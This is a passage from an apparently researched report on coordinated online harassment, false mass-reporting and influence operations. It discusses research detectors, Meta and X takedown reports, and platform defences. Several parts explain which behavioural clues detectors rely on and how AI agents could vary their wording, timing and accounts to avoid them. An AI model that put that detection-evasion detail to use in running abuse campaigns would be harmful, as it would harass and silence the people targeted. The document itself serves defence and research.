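| Common origin | The senders may have answered the same call to attack | A news story or a popular account mentioned the target |

Proportions are often more useful than counts. Suppose 10% of the strangers who reply to a user normally have accounts less than three months old. The platform would then expect about three such accounts among 30 replies from strangers. If it finds 18, popularity is a poor explanation, because a popular post usually brings more people with old accounts as well. A normal proportion of new accounts would not rule out an attack, though, since operators can buy old accounts.

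Checking whether accounts had prior contact with the target is the best way to catch the slow campaign in the example. It is unusual for ten strangers to return every day for a month, even if the hourly count always looks normal.

### Finding attacked posts and the accounts behind them

Pote, Elmas and colleagues tested whether software could recognise an attack from the replies under a post (*Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, 2025). They used 43 archives of state-backed operations that Twitter had released between October 2018 and December 2021. The archives listed the operations' accounts, which let the researchers find 96,041 tweets by outsiders that had each drawn at least five direct replies from those accounts. These tweets came from 15,016 people and organisations.

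Journalists, news outlets, state officials and politicians were the main targets in the two campaigns the researchers examined closely, from Serbia and Egypt. Targets had a median of 22,540 followers, and most had only one tweet attacked. The median attacked tweet received eight replies from the operation, though 54 tweets received more than 1,000. The median delay was three hours. A detector set to flag sudden floods of replies would therefore miss many of these attacks.

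The study probably underrepresents the people whom attacks hurt most. Twitter had suspended 5,041 of the targets by the time of the analysis, and the researchers could not find another 3,992 accounts, possibly because their owners had deleted them. These missing accounts would include those of anyone who left Twitter because of the abuse, and the researchers could not study them further.

"Attack" here includes organised friendly replies as well as hostile ones. The Serbian operation flooded opposition politicians with negative comments, but it also sent supportive replies to promote President Vučić. The detectors look for organised replying of either kind, so a platform would have to check separately for abuse.

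The first detector looks for attacked tweets. The researchers compared 3,866 of them with the same number of tweets that the same people posted after the operation's last reply, which is close to asking whether the replies differ from a person's normal pattern. For every reply, they recorded:

- the likes, retweets and replies it received
- its mentions, hashtags and links
- its delay after the original tweet
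- its similarity in meaning to the other replies

They summarised each of these eight attributes with 12 statistics, such as the mean and the range, and added three counts for the tweet itself, making 99 features.

The second detector is designed to identify the operation's accounts among those that replied to an attacked tweet. It uses 76 features, including the account's age and activity. Similarity to other people's replies was the most useful. The operation's accounts had a median age of about four months, compared with two years for ordinary repliers.

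| | Attacked tweets | Attacking accounts, equal numbers | Attacking accounts, real proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 73% | 93% | 70% |
| Recall | 87% | 92% | 72% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The last column is the most informative because only about 0.9% of the repliers belonged to an operation. The detector found 72% of them and wrongly flagged about 0.3% of everyone else, which is a good result. But three in ten of its flags were wrong, and it had the advantage of starting from tweets already known to be under attack.

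The tweet detector is much less ready for use. Its test set had equal numbers of attacked and ordinary tweets, and judging by its scores, it wrongly flagged about a third of the ordinary ones. If 1% of tweets on a platform were under attack, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

The tweet detector also did badly on unfamiliar campaigns. A rule that flagged every tweet would have an F1 score of 0.67 on a balanced test set, and the detector beat that in only 3 of the 30 tests where it was trained on one campaign and tested on another. Pote and colleagues take the results as a sign that the detector can generalise, which seems too generous. The account detector generalised better, though unevenly. When trained on a Honduran campaign, it scored at least 0.89 on all the others, but when trained on the Serbian one, it scored between 0.48 and 0.76.

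All of this data predates language-model agents, which could weaken two of the clues. The tweet detector relied heavily on the likes and retweets that replies received, perhaps because the Serbian accounts boosted one another. Agents used only to upset one person don't need to do that. The account detector relied on replies with similar meanings, but agents could each make a different accusation. X's changes to its data policy prevented the researchers from testing either detector on live attacks.

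### Do attacks make journalists post less?

Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025), in *The Chilling*, tried to measure the harm as well as the attack. They collected about 3.1 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, including both posts by 13 female journalists and the replies to them. All 13 had at least 11,000 followers and wrote in English, and five were from China.

Two annotators labelled about 5,000 replies per journalist. They classed a toxic reply as an attack if it insulted the journalist personally, or if it was addressed to someone else in the thread and concerned the topic of her post. They classed friendly replies as support, and nearly all others as coming from bystanders. They agreed on only 70% of the labels at first, then settled their differences and refined the rules.

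A classifier learned to apply these labels to the remaining replies. It represented each conversation as a tree, with the journalist's post at the root and each reply attached to the message it answered. This structure helps identify the target of a reply such as "you're an idiot", which may be aimed at the journalist or at one of her attackers. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for an older method designed to find coordinated accounts from their activity over time.

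The researchers then measured how long each journalist waited before posting again. The median wait was about 46 hours after a post that drew no attacks, and almost the same when attacks made up less than 20% of the replies. When attacks made up more than 80%, the journalists typically waited about 23.5 hours longer.

That is consistent with intimidation but not strong evidence of it. The comparison pools all 13 journalists, so the gap could arise if those who post rarely also receive a higher proportion of attacks. Attacks are measured as a proportion, so a post whose only reply is hostile would apparently count as a heavily attacked conversation. The paper is inconsistent about one chart, which shows a slightly shorter wait after heavy attacks according to the text but a longer one according to the caption. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that news events, editorial schedules and personal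 habits could also affect the timing. A better test would compare each journalist with herself before and after attacks of different sizes.

The evidence of coordination is weaker still. The attackers tended to reply to people and topics close to their own interests, which the researchers call "implicit coordination", but the researchers had no evidence that the attackers planned anything together. Sincere critics who care about a single subject would probably behave the same way.

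### Raids that somebody calls in public

Investigators have better evidence of organisation when they can find the call to attack. A raid typically begins when someone posts a link to a video on a forum and other users follow it to leave abusive comments. *You Know What to Do* (2018) describes an early study of raids from /pol/, a politics board on the anonymous forum 4chan. The study measured how many hateful comments a YouTube video received per second, and how closely the timing of its comments matched that of posts in the forum thread that linked to it. Videos whose comments were nearly synchronised with the thread received more hate. They were also more likely to share commenters, which suggests that the same people were moving from target to target.

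Saeed and colleagues tried to identify the community behind a raid. Their candidates were /pol/, the pro-Trump Reddit forum r/The_Donald, and a group of 16 Reddit forums related to "incels", men who resent their lack of a sexual partner. TubeRaider works in three steps:

1. It finds the 20 words that most distinguish each community from the other two.
2. It finds peaks in a video's comments.
3. It measures how prominent the 60 words are in the comments during a peak, and a classifier picks one of the communities or none.

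On 200 videos, including 50 unrelated ones about subjects such as sport and music, it chose the correct answer from four options 75.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

This accuracy measures how well the system identifies where a video had been linked, which is not quite the same as identifying who raided it. One of the paper's examples is a news video about a gun-control bill, with comments such as "I will defy and ignore every single one". The commenters may have come from r/The_Donald, but several of the comments are ordinary political opposition. The system also needs at least 90 comments in a peak. In a larger trial on 9,999 videos, 8,644 fell short of that, so the system could miss a raid on a small creator. Saeed and colleagues recommend using it only as a warning for people to check, partly because an error would mean falsely accusing a whole community.

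An operator who directs agents privately removes most of this evidence. Investigators have no public thread whose timing they can compare with the replies. The agents don't belong to a community whose slang would identify them, and any slang they did use might only point to the wrong people. Saeed and colleagues also expected independent raiders to struggle to coordinate closely enough to mislead the system. That was reasonable for strangers, but agents can all receive the same instructions. Overlap in commenters is the evidence most likely to remain, if the operator uses the same accounts against several targets.

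### Detecting false complaints

A platform can monitor complaints about a user in the same way as replies. A jump from two complaints a month to 400 in a day is unusual, though the user may have posted something terrible. Only the platform can spot such a jump, since targets usually don't learn about the complaints until they lose a post or an account, as Hui Bo reportedly did.

The complainants' records offer a further clue. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compared the number of complaints that each user of Yahoo Answers had made with the number that human inspectors upheld. The two were highly correlated, so most people were reporting honestly. A platform could turn such a record into a simple score:

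reliability = (upheld complaints + 1) / (all complaints + 2)

Someone who had filed 50 complaints would score 0.88 if 45 were upheld and 0.06 if 2 were. An account that had never complained before would score 0.5, because the platform knows nothing about it. Adding up the scores of 400 such accounts would be a mistake, because their complaints may all come from one person. The number of complaints should affect how soon a moderator looks at a post, but the decision should depend only on whether the post breaks a rule.

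This score works only if moderators judge the complaints correctly. In Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026), one victim describes an account that threatened to have a whole page taken down unless certain posts were removed. Within two days, the account had made false claims against about seven posts, and Meta had accepted them. Under the formula above, each success would have made the false accuser look more reliable. A platform therefore has to correct the accuser's record when a victim wins an appeal. Such corrections may be rare, since *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that often the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is through more AI.

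The wording of complaints used to help identify false ones too. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes "false flaggers" whose reports relied on stereotyped stories and contained jokes or invented names that gave them away. A language model could easily write a more plausible complaint, so wording is probably less useful as a clue now.

Some people who file false reports make little effort to hide it. Global Voices found people who announced takedowns in advance and posted screenshots to celebrate them. BusinessWorld describes E47, a Vietnamese Facebook group that mobilised its members to report posts they disliked until Facebook removed the group in July 2021. A moderator who searched for the target's name might find such a group before any statistical method did.

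Members of the separate Vietnamese network that Meta removed later that year sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against a target, according to Gleicher. Many operators also kept fake accounts that posed as their targets, then reported the real accounts as fake. To catch this, a moderator would need to compare the creation dates and histories of both accounts, not just their names and photographs.

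Platforms disclose very little about how well they detect these attacks. On its *Security* page, Meta reports removing more than 200 networks since 2017, but that total combines mass reporting and brigading with espionage and covert influence operations. The five threat areas in Meta's August 2026 report include neither mass reporting nor brigading. Outsiders would learn more if platforms published how many complaints arrived in sudden bursts, how many of those complaints moderators rejected, and how many penalties were later reversed.

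Punishing false complaints might deter them, but it could also deter honest ones. Yahoo Answers did not penalise mistaken reports, possibly for that reason. By contrast, *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (Hakami, Shafin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would charge the cost of investigations to proven abusers and abusive reporters. The system is only a design. A victim who feared a bill might not report, so a platform that adopted it would need to distinguish carefully between a lie and an honest mistake.

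### What if the target deserves the criticism?

Suppose a minister cuts a disability benefit and receives 5,000 furious replies in an evening. Most come from strangers, many are rude, and a campaign group has urged its members to write. On nearly every measure in this section, that looks like a brigade. When Facebook banned brigading and mass reporting, Axios' *Activist movements drive misinformation mayhem* (2021) noted that members of broad social movements often use the same tactics. Pote and colleagues warn that their detectors might flag activists, and they want a person to check every result.

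The objection is largely correct, because evidence from the target's side can show that someone is receiving an overwhelming amount of hostility but not whether it is organised or deserved. Some signs would still help, such as an excess of new accounts or dozens of replies that make the same odd claim. But a political crisis may also prompt people to join the platform, and members of a campaign group may copy a suggested message. Nor can a platform solve the problem by ignoring attacks on powerful people, since politicians and officials were among the main targets of the state-backed operations.

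The platform can still do several things that would be harmless if the crowd turned out to be sincere:

- let the target filter what they see, while the replies stay visible to everyone else
- suspend automatic penalties against the target until a person has read the reported posts
- keep a record of the replies and complaints, in case the accounts disappear
- remove threats and other posts that break the rules on their own

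A death threat breaks the rules however many people send it, so moderators can identify the violation without knowing whether the senders coordinated.

Suspending the senders, or hiding their replies from the public, requires proof that they were deceiving people or breaking a rule. So does a public notice that the target is under "coordinated attack", because it would let the minister dismiss 5,000 real constituents as bots. Some measures that Wang and colleagues suggest also fall into this riskier category, such as delaying posts from groups that repeatedly reply on similar topics or to similar people. In the minister's case, that rule would delay posts from the people whom the benefit cut affects most.

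## What do company takedown reports show, and what do they leave out?

Takedown reports are good evidence that particular networks existed and of what those networks did. They can't show how many networks a company missed, and the recent ones contain very little about harassment. Meta's reports from 2026, for example, deal mainly with scams, organised crime, terrorism and covert influence operations. Defenders can still use the reports to learn how coordinated networks use AI and which signs reveal them.

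### What AI did in the networks Meta removed

Meta identified some use of generative AI in every influence network in its August 2026 report. In its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in December 2025, Meta had said only that many of the networks it disrupted were at least testing AI.

The networks that used AI did so in very different ways, though. One Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and gave its imaginary analysts AI-generated photographs and videos. The network had 24 accounts and Pages and only a few hundred followers. The Israeli commercial operation described earlier used an AI service to write comments in bulk, and Meta removed 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to it. The other eight case studies in the report add up to 319 accounts.

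Automation probably explains the difference in size, since few people could run more than 1,000 accounts by hand. But a large, crude network gives a platform more accounts to compare, so this one may have been the easiest to catch.

The Israeli operation also set up brands that criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, and ran anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns in several countries. It used a small cluster of bots to target New York's mayoral campaign by commenting on Facebook and posting in local groups. Meta doesn't say whether the operation sent abuse to any candidate.

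Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Pakistani network that used AI for a wider range of tasks. Its operators, whom Meta linked to the Pakistani military's public relations wing, used AI to write posts and comments in several languages, make video interviews with nonexistent journalists, and identify potential targets. Identifying targets is the use most relevant to harassment, but Meta doesn't say who the targets were, what the network did to them, or whether a person chose them in the end.

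Meta's statement that hostile groups have not yet used agents "extensively at scale" is also less reassuring for individuals than for elections, because it would still be true if ten agents were harassing one person.

### How Meta found them

Only four of the nine case studies in the August report explain how Meta came across the network. It found three through its own investigations and one through information that OpenAI had shared. Meta says it identified all the networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and analysis of their connections, but it doesn't say which evidence it used for each network.

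The case studies describe some signs of coordination. Operators targeting Hungary's election renamed a set of dormant Pages at the same time, just before launching their campaign. One cluster in a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria posted identical messages from different accounts in quick succession. Tailored text would at least partly remove the second sign, but it would not hide the simultaneous renaming. To judge whether detection will still work against agents, a defender would need to know how many of these networks Meta caught through account behavior like the renaming and how many through matching text.

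Some of the most useful evidence in takedown reports covers what operators did after a removal. In its March report, Meta describes taking down 8 Facebook accounts and 294 Instagram accounts that Iranian operators had used to target Americans. These accounts had detailed fake identities, including a political scientist with a doctorate and an Albanian cartoonist. The operators soon came back with simpler accounts. Some were dormant, and the active ones did almost nothing but comment.

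Meta's automated systems removed some of the returning accounts, but its staff had to remove the rest, so automation missed part of a network that Meta already knew about and was watching for. The replacements are also a better model for harassment accounts than the originals were, because an account that sends insults doesn't need fake credentials such as a doctorate.

### Does behavioural detection still work?

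Meta wrote in December 2025 that it had "yet to see AI enable a step change" in operators' ability to evade detection. By August it was more cautious, saying that behavioural detection was still effective but that the underlying dynamics had shifted and the defenders' advantage was "likely not indefinite". It expects future contests to depend less on content quality than on how fast each side can adapt and how much it can do.

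Meta's takedown reports are limited evidence that its detection methods work, because they cover only the networks it caught. If Meta found nine networks, it could publish nine case studies and report that its methods worked, whether ten networks had been active or 100.

The claim is also somewhat circular. A company that searches mainly for behavioural signals will find networks that produce them. Meta could then truthfully say that such signals exposed every network it found, even if most networks had stopped producing them.

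Meta and the researchers who warned about AI swarms in *Science* seem to disagree, but both could be right because Meta is describing operators it has already caught, while the researchers are mostly describing operators that may appear later. The researchers expect swarms to vary their rhythm and wording until detectors no longer connect the accounts. Meta's reports can't show that such swarms are absent, and the researchers have no confirmed example of one that evaded a platform using its private data.

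The one direct way for outsiders to measure what a platform misses is to put fake activity on it and see what survives. Researchers did roughly this for a NATO study, buying likes, comments and followers in 2025. Most of the accounts that delivered them on Facebook and Instagram were still there five weeks later, although Meta considers its detection robust. Meta may have given these accounts lower priority because they sold engagement and did not run political campaigns, and it might give harassment accounts low priority too.

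Another way is to compare two independent lists of networks, much as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again:

estimated total = (networks on first list × networks on second list) / networks on both

Suppose Meta finds 50 networks in a year and outside researchers, working separately, find 20, including 10 that Meta also found. The researchers found a fifth of the networks Meta found, so their 20 are probably about a fifth of all networks, which would make the total about 100. The two groups found 60 different networks between them, so about 40 went undetected.

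The estimate is too low if both groups tend to miss the same networks. They probably do, since a few accounts attacking one private person are hard for anyone to find. The calculation would be possible only if Meta said which outside tips were about networks it already knew of.

### Where did the harassment figures go?

Meta used to describe brigading and mass-reporting networks separately. The table follows both through five of its threat reports.

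| Report | Brigading | Mass reporting |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | One network, in Italy and France | One network, in Vietnam |
| August 2022 | About 300 accounts in India | About 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages in Indonesia |
| February 2023 | No network among the three it announced | One network in Bolivia, which also broke the rules on inauthentic behaviour |
| March 2026 | No section | No section |
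| August 2026 | No section | No section |

The older case studies contain the kind of detail defenders need. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) describes how some members of the Indian brigade called for attacks on activists, comedians and actors whose posts they considered offensive to Hindus, and others then filled the comments under the target's posts. When a target hid or deleted a post, members celebrated a "successful raid". The brigade used both authentic and duplicate accounts, and Meta's automated systems had already disabled many of them for hate speech or harassment.

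*Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023) linked a network in Bolivia to the government and the ruling party. The network used fake accounts to praise the government and filed false complaints en masse to try to silence the opposition. A report that counted the network only as an influence operation would have left out the attack on the government's critics.

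Even in 2022, the separate figures did not cover all organised harassment. Meta put some of it in a third category, coordinated violating networks, meaning groups that work together to break its rules using real or fake accounts. This category included about 2,000 accounts, Pages and Groups in India that directed sexual content and abuse at women. One of those accounts targeted at least 700 people. The brigading figure of 300 accounts did not include this larger case.

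Meta may still be removing such networks despite the missing sections. It said in March 2026 that it aims to report comprehensively only on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and that its other chapters are snapshots of threats it chose to highlight. Automation may be another reason for the missing sections. In 2022 Meta planned to investigate brigading and mass reporting by hand at first, then use what it learned to improve automated detection. If that happened, an automated system may now remove a brigade's accounts one by one, without anyone writing a case study about the network. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the reports whether brigading has grown or shrunk since 2022.

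Meta also reports less often than it used to. Meta's (2026) list of threat disruptions shows reports on inauthentic behaviour nearly every month in 2020 and 2021, quarterly threat reports from 2022, and half-yearly ones in 2026. A target under attack today would have to wait months to read about the people responsible, if Meta reported on them at all.

### X removes 42,000 chatbot accounts

X announces removals in posts by its staff. In July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the company had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Agents that harass someone would also rely mainly on replies, but most of these accounts were posting bland commentary about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion, according to Bier's explanation quoted in Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*.

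Bier added that 99.99% of spam on X is motivated by money, but X published no data with the claim. Even if the claim is true, the remaining 0.01% could include enough accounts for several harassment campaigns. Analytics Insight's *X Removes 1.7 Million Bots in Major Cleanup Drive* reports that X removed 1.7 million reply-spam bots in a week during an earlier sweep. If 0.01% of those bots were run for reasons other than money, that would be 170 accounts, enough for 17 grudge campaigns of the ten-account size priced earlier.

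The posts give a rare indication of how quickly a platform can react. One spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one, and Bier put X's usual response time at 12 to 18 hours. That may be fast enough to make spam unprofitable, but a target who receives hundreds of insults in one evening would get no help until the next day.

X did not say how many of the 42,000 removals were mistakes. One user replied to Bier that X had flagged their account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after the user asked for a review. One case isn't enough to estimate the error rate, but it shows that this sweep, or another at about the same time, caught at least one real person.

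### The bot farm that almost nobody saw

In late August 2026, X said that its safety team had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Of these, 200 had posted about American data centres in a way that X thought could manipulate a legitimate debate. Stan (2026) notes in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that X named none of the accounts. X did publish some screenshots, which were enough for a partial check.

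Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, noticed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", in the screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson system that keeps data from suspended X accounts. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Most linked to news, including local coverage of an auction that sets what a power grid pays for future supply. Some carried AI-generated cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich while families opened their electricity bills.

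At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill called the episode a "non-story". X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views when Stan reported on it.

Linvill's check supports part of what X said. The accounts existed, they posted about data centres, and X apparently stopped them early. The check doesn't show that they influenced anyone, and it covers fewer than a third of the 200 accounts. The reported figures also don't quite match, since 59 accounts posting at least twice would have produced at least 118 posts, though this may be because some posts didn't use the hashtag. Stan's outlet had not reviewed the spreadsheet behind the count.

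Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments* (2026) points to some support from another company, a June report in which OpenAI described ChatGPT users linked to China who had probably used fake accounts to post on social media. They too had shared genuine news stories about capacity auctions. OpenAI's evidence came from its users' requests and Clemson's from posts on X, so the two are fairly independent. The shared subject makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that they concern the same effort.

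X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts, 99.9% of the farm, posted about. They may have advertised cryptocurrency, attacked dissidents or sat unused until someone bought them, and nobody outside X can tell which. For anyone who defends targets of harassment, this gap matters far more than the part about data centres. The Chinese "cyber special operations" unit also claimed to run thousands of fake accounts, but nothing public connects it with this farm.

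### Why totals say little about harassment

Platforms often announce very large takedown numbers. Meta removes hundreds of millions of fake accounts every quarter, usually before anyone reports them. Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) cites Bier's statement in April that X was suspending 208 bots a minute. At that rate, X would remove 42,000 accounts in under three and a half hours, so the number alone doesn't show whether the July announcement describes routine removals or a much more difficult investigation.

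These totals count accounts, which is a poor way to measure harassment. A bot that the platform blocks at registration, before it posts anything, counts the same as an account that tormented someone for six months. A spammer who registers a million disposable accounts can double the total without harming anyone in particular, while removing ten accounts that drove a journalist offline would not visibly change it. The total can also rise either because the platform is catching a larger share of the accounts that break its rules or because there are more of them.

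Figures for abusive posts are closer to the subject, but they can change when reviewers label posts differently. Meta estimates how common bullying and harassment are on a platform by having reviewers label samples of content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the estimate for Facebook rose that quarter, largely because changes to reviewers' training and working methods affected how they labelled the samples. The rise therefore doesn't show that people were treating each other worse.

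Prevalence also doesn't show how abuse is distributed among its targets. Suppose a million posts include 500 insults. The platform would report a prevalence of 0.05% whether 500 people received one insult each or one person received all 500, but only the second case looks like a pile-on. To reveal pile-ons, a platform would have to publish how many people received more than, say, 50 abusive replies in a day.

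The same Meta report includes an error rate, which is unusual. About one in ten pieces of content that Meta removed should have stayed up, which is a precision of roughly 90% for removals of all kinds. Meta gives no separate figure for the accounts it removes as part of a network, where a person can lose their whole account through one mistake.

### Who can check the companies?

Meta gives outsiders more information than X did in August. It publishes technical indicators from the influence operations it removes and shares formerly public content from those networks with vetted researchers through its Influence Operations Research Archive. Researchers can use the archive to test whether a network behaved as Meta described, but not to find networks that Meta missed. Formerly public content also would not include the private messages or false complaints that matter in harassment. Meta aims for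 full coverage only of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so a brigade of real people may never enter the archive.

Linvill could check X's claim only because Clemson had kept a copy of posts that X later took down. Such copies have become harder to make. Twitter ended free data access in 2023, and X's later changes to its data policy stopped Pote and colleagues from testing their reply-attack detectors on live attacks. Researchers who start looking after a removal usually find nothing, so to check a future announcement they have to collect data before they know what it will cover.

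Companies also benefit from outside leads. In 2022 Clemson researchers told Meta about a small group of accounts that appeared to come from China. Meta followed the lead to a much larger network of 596 Facebook accounts, along with Pages, Groups and Instagram accounts, and found links to the Royal Malaysia Police. The network attacked critics of Malaysia's government, and its operators worked office hours with lunch breaks. The researchers had spotted a real operation, but Meta needed its own records to identify the right country.

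AI companies now exchange similar leads with platforms. Meta told OpenAI about a Russian network that was targeting African countries, and OpenAI investigated independently and removed the network's access to its models. OpenAI, in turn, told Meta about the Burke Institute. These exchanges help because, according to Meta, operators often divide their work among several companies' models, so each company sees only a piece that looks harmless. But the companies mostly confirm one another's findings in private, so readers still have to trust at least one of them.

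The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data that companies don't volunteer. Article 40 requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, including data that isn't public. A national regulator decides which researchers and requests qualify. In principle, researchers could request complaint records or the registration details of accounts that attacked the same person, neither of which they can collect from outside the company.

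Which data researchers request will matter as much as whether they get it. More data about removed networks would repeat the selection problem, because it would cover only accounts the platform had already caught. A random sample of accounts that replied to people during sudden surges of abuse, including those the platform examined and left alone, would let researchers estimate for the first time how much organised harassment the platform's detectors miss.

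## Which defences limit the harm when detection fails?

The most dependable defence is to let the target decide who can reach them. A limit on replies works equally well against people, scripts and agents, and nobody has to decide first whether an account is automated. It doesn't stop attackers from posting about the target elsewhere or filing false complaints. Rate limits, identity checks, labels and refusals by AI models can make a campaign slower or more expensive, but a patient operator with some money can probably still run one.

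### Choosing who can reply

On X, someone who posts can let everyone reply, or only accounts they follow or mention. In October 2023 X added an option to accept replies only from verified users, which Fortune (2023) reported was free to use. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that since March 2026 users can also limit replies to chosen regions, such as Europe or South Asia. A region filter would suit a local politician better than an exiled dissident, whose supporters and attackers may live in the same countries.

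X also began testing a wider circle in March, consisting of the accounts a user follows and the accounts those accounts follow. Roboin (2026) reports that early access was limited to Premium+, the top paid plan. If a user follows 300 accounts and each follows 400 others, the circle would admit up to 120,000 accounts, depending on overlap. Many would be strangers, but a new account would get in only if one of the 300 followed it. A circle built from followers would instead let attackers admit themselves, because an account can follow anyone. Even so, if one of the 300 follows back every stranger, attackers could get in by following that account.

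Digital Today reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said no technology could solve spam replies on cryptocurrency accounts and presented this wider circle as effectively the only countermeasure. But Bier was talking about spammers, who usually move on when they can't reply. Someone with a grudge may quote the post instead, or start harassing the target's friends.

Instagram's Limits feature, introduced in 2021, temporarily hides comments and message requests from people who don't follow the user or only recently started to. It suits a sudden pile-on because the target can turn it off once the pile-on ends.

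There is little evidence of how much any of these settings help. In July 2023 Twitter let users accept private messages only from verified users and people they follow. It said that message spam fell by 70% from the week before (Fortune, 2023). The drop is large, but the figure is Twitter's own and covers a single week. It also measures spam rather than harassment, and doesn't show how many wanted messages users missed.

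The main drawback of tools that limit replies is that they also block wanted messages. Suppose a journalist gets 1,000 replies in a day. Strangers send 960 of them, of which 900 are hostile and 60 are from people who want to help, ask a question or offer a tip. The other 40 come from accounts in the journalist's circle. Limiting replies to that circle would block all 900 hostile replies, but also the 60 wanted ones from strangers. A better design would put replies from unknown accounts in a separate folder, so the journalist could read them later or not at all.

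### Sharing the work of reading

A target can ask someone they trust to check that folder. Reading the 960 replies at ten seconds each would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Agents could make the job unmanageable. The campaign priced earlier sent 4,000 replies a day, which would take 11 hours to read at the same pace. Software could sort the folder by hostility first. Its mistakes would matter less than a moderator's, because a wrongly sorted reply would still be in the folder.

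If a helper reviews messages for the target, the helper has to read the abuse instead. The platform also has to cooperate, or the target may end up sharing a password. Block Party, an app that put Twitter mentions from strangers into a folder that helpers could review, suspended that service in 2023 after Twitter changed the terms for using its data.

On Bluesky, users can subscribe to a shared blocklist that somebody else maintains, and mute or block every account on it. If an operator uses the same accounts against 20 subscribers in turn, the first victim's report can protect the other 19. The operator would then need new accounts for each victim. A list helps much less when a private grudge has only one victim, because accounts are added only after they have attacked somebody.

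A shared blocklist requires a judgement about each account, but a mistaken entry harms the account less than a suspension would, though it can still do harm if thousands of people subscribe to the list. A maintainer may add people who merely argued with them, and attackers can try to get their target listed by complaining to maintainers, as they do with platforms. Maintainers could reduce both problems by recording a reason for each entry and letting old entries expire.

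### Slowing every account down

A platform adds friction by requiring a little time, money or effort from every account. Friction works best when ordinary users hardly notice the requirement and an operator has to meet it hundreds of times.

Rate limits are the simplest kind. In the priced campaign, 200 accounts each sent 20 replies a day to one target. Suppose that the platform let an account send only five replies a day to any person who doesn't follow it. The operator would need 800 accounts at a time to send the same 4,000 replies:

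accounts needed = replies per day / replies allowed per account per day

If each account costs $8 and has to be replaced twice, the accounts would cost $19,200 instead of $4,800. Someone with a private grudge would be affected less. For example, a person with ten accounts that each send ten replies a day could buy ten more for $80, or keep the same ten and send only 50 replies a day, which is still a lot for one person to receive.

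Some ordinary users would hit the limit too, usually during an argument. The platform could exempt accounts that the recipient has answered, but that would help attackers who provoke the recipient into replying, as Hui Bo's attackers reportedly did.

A platform can also close the routes that software uses to post. In February 2026 X blocked most replies that programs send through its API, although it exempted enterprise customers and public-utility apps and still allowed programs to publish posts that weren't replies. PiunikaWeb (2026) expected scripts that post AI-written replies to fail completely, but in July X was still removing tens of thousands of chatbot reply accounts. The rule doesn't cover software that works through a browser. It may still help by pushing agents towards browsers, where a platform can examine typing and mouse movements. It also hurts developers of harmless reply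 bots that X did not exempt.

Account-age rules, which many Reddit communities already use, stop new accounts from replying to strangers or hold their posts for review. These rules force an operator to plan ahead or buy an old account. By the asking prices in DomainTools' survey, an old X account costs $11 more than a new one. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) also points out that a company wanting to plant a recommendation on Reddit can buy an old account. New users can only wait, and some of them will be victims of harassment who abandoned an earlier account.

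Phone checks are weak, since buying a verification costs cents for most large platforms. AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people working for Iranian propaganda institutions who used foreign phone numbers to verify their accounts, although Anthropic blocks access from Iran.

Payment checks raise an operator's costs, and a bank card may lead investigators to a name. X now sells verification as part of a subscription, so its option to limit replies to verified accounts is partly a payment check. But a card shows only that somebody could pay. The check also excludes people without the money or a bank account, and a person hiding from an abusive partner may not want the charge on a shared statement.

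### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood checks that an account belongs to a unique human, ideally without revealing who. Reddit announced a similar check on 25 March 2026. Reddit will ask an account to verify only if its behaviour looks automated, for instance because it posts too fast, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Accounts that fail may be restricted, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

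Reddit's approach spares most users any inconvenience and causes little trouble for a person flagged by mistake. But it does little to limit harm when detection fails, because an agent that Reddit's detectors miss is never asked to complete the check.

Reddit started with passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a device that the owner unlocks with a face, fingerprint or PIN. It has also considered World ID, which scans people's eyes to confirm that they have not registered before. The methods prove different things:

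| Check | What it shows | Can it limit each person to one account? | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Somebody with the device probably approved the request | No | People without a suitable device |
| Biometric service | The person has not registered with the service before | Yes | Trusting a company with a scan of one's body |
| Government ID | Somebody presented a document in a particular name | Yes, if the platform or its contractor keeps a record | Loss of anonymity; people without papers |

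Reddit acknowledges that passkeys give "no proof of individuality", so one operator could pass the check for many accounts. A biometric service could prevent that, but the most serious weakness of all three checks is that they show only that a person was present for the check, not who is posting an hour later. A verified person can lend the account to an agent or sell it, and some probably would, since the Moldovan propaganda network found recruits willing to post for a few dollars a post. Repeating the check would make lending less convenient, but the lender might need only a few seconds to approve each request.

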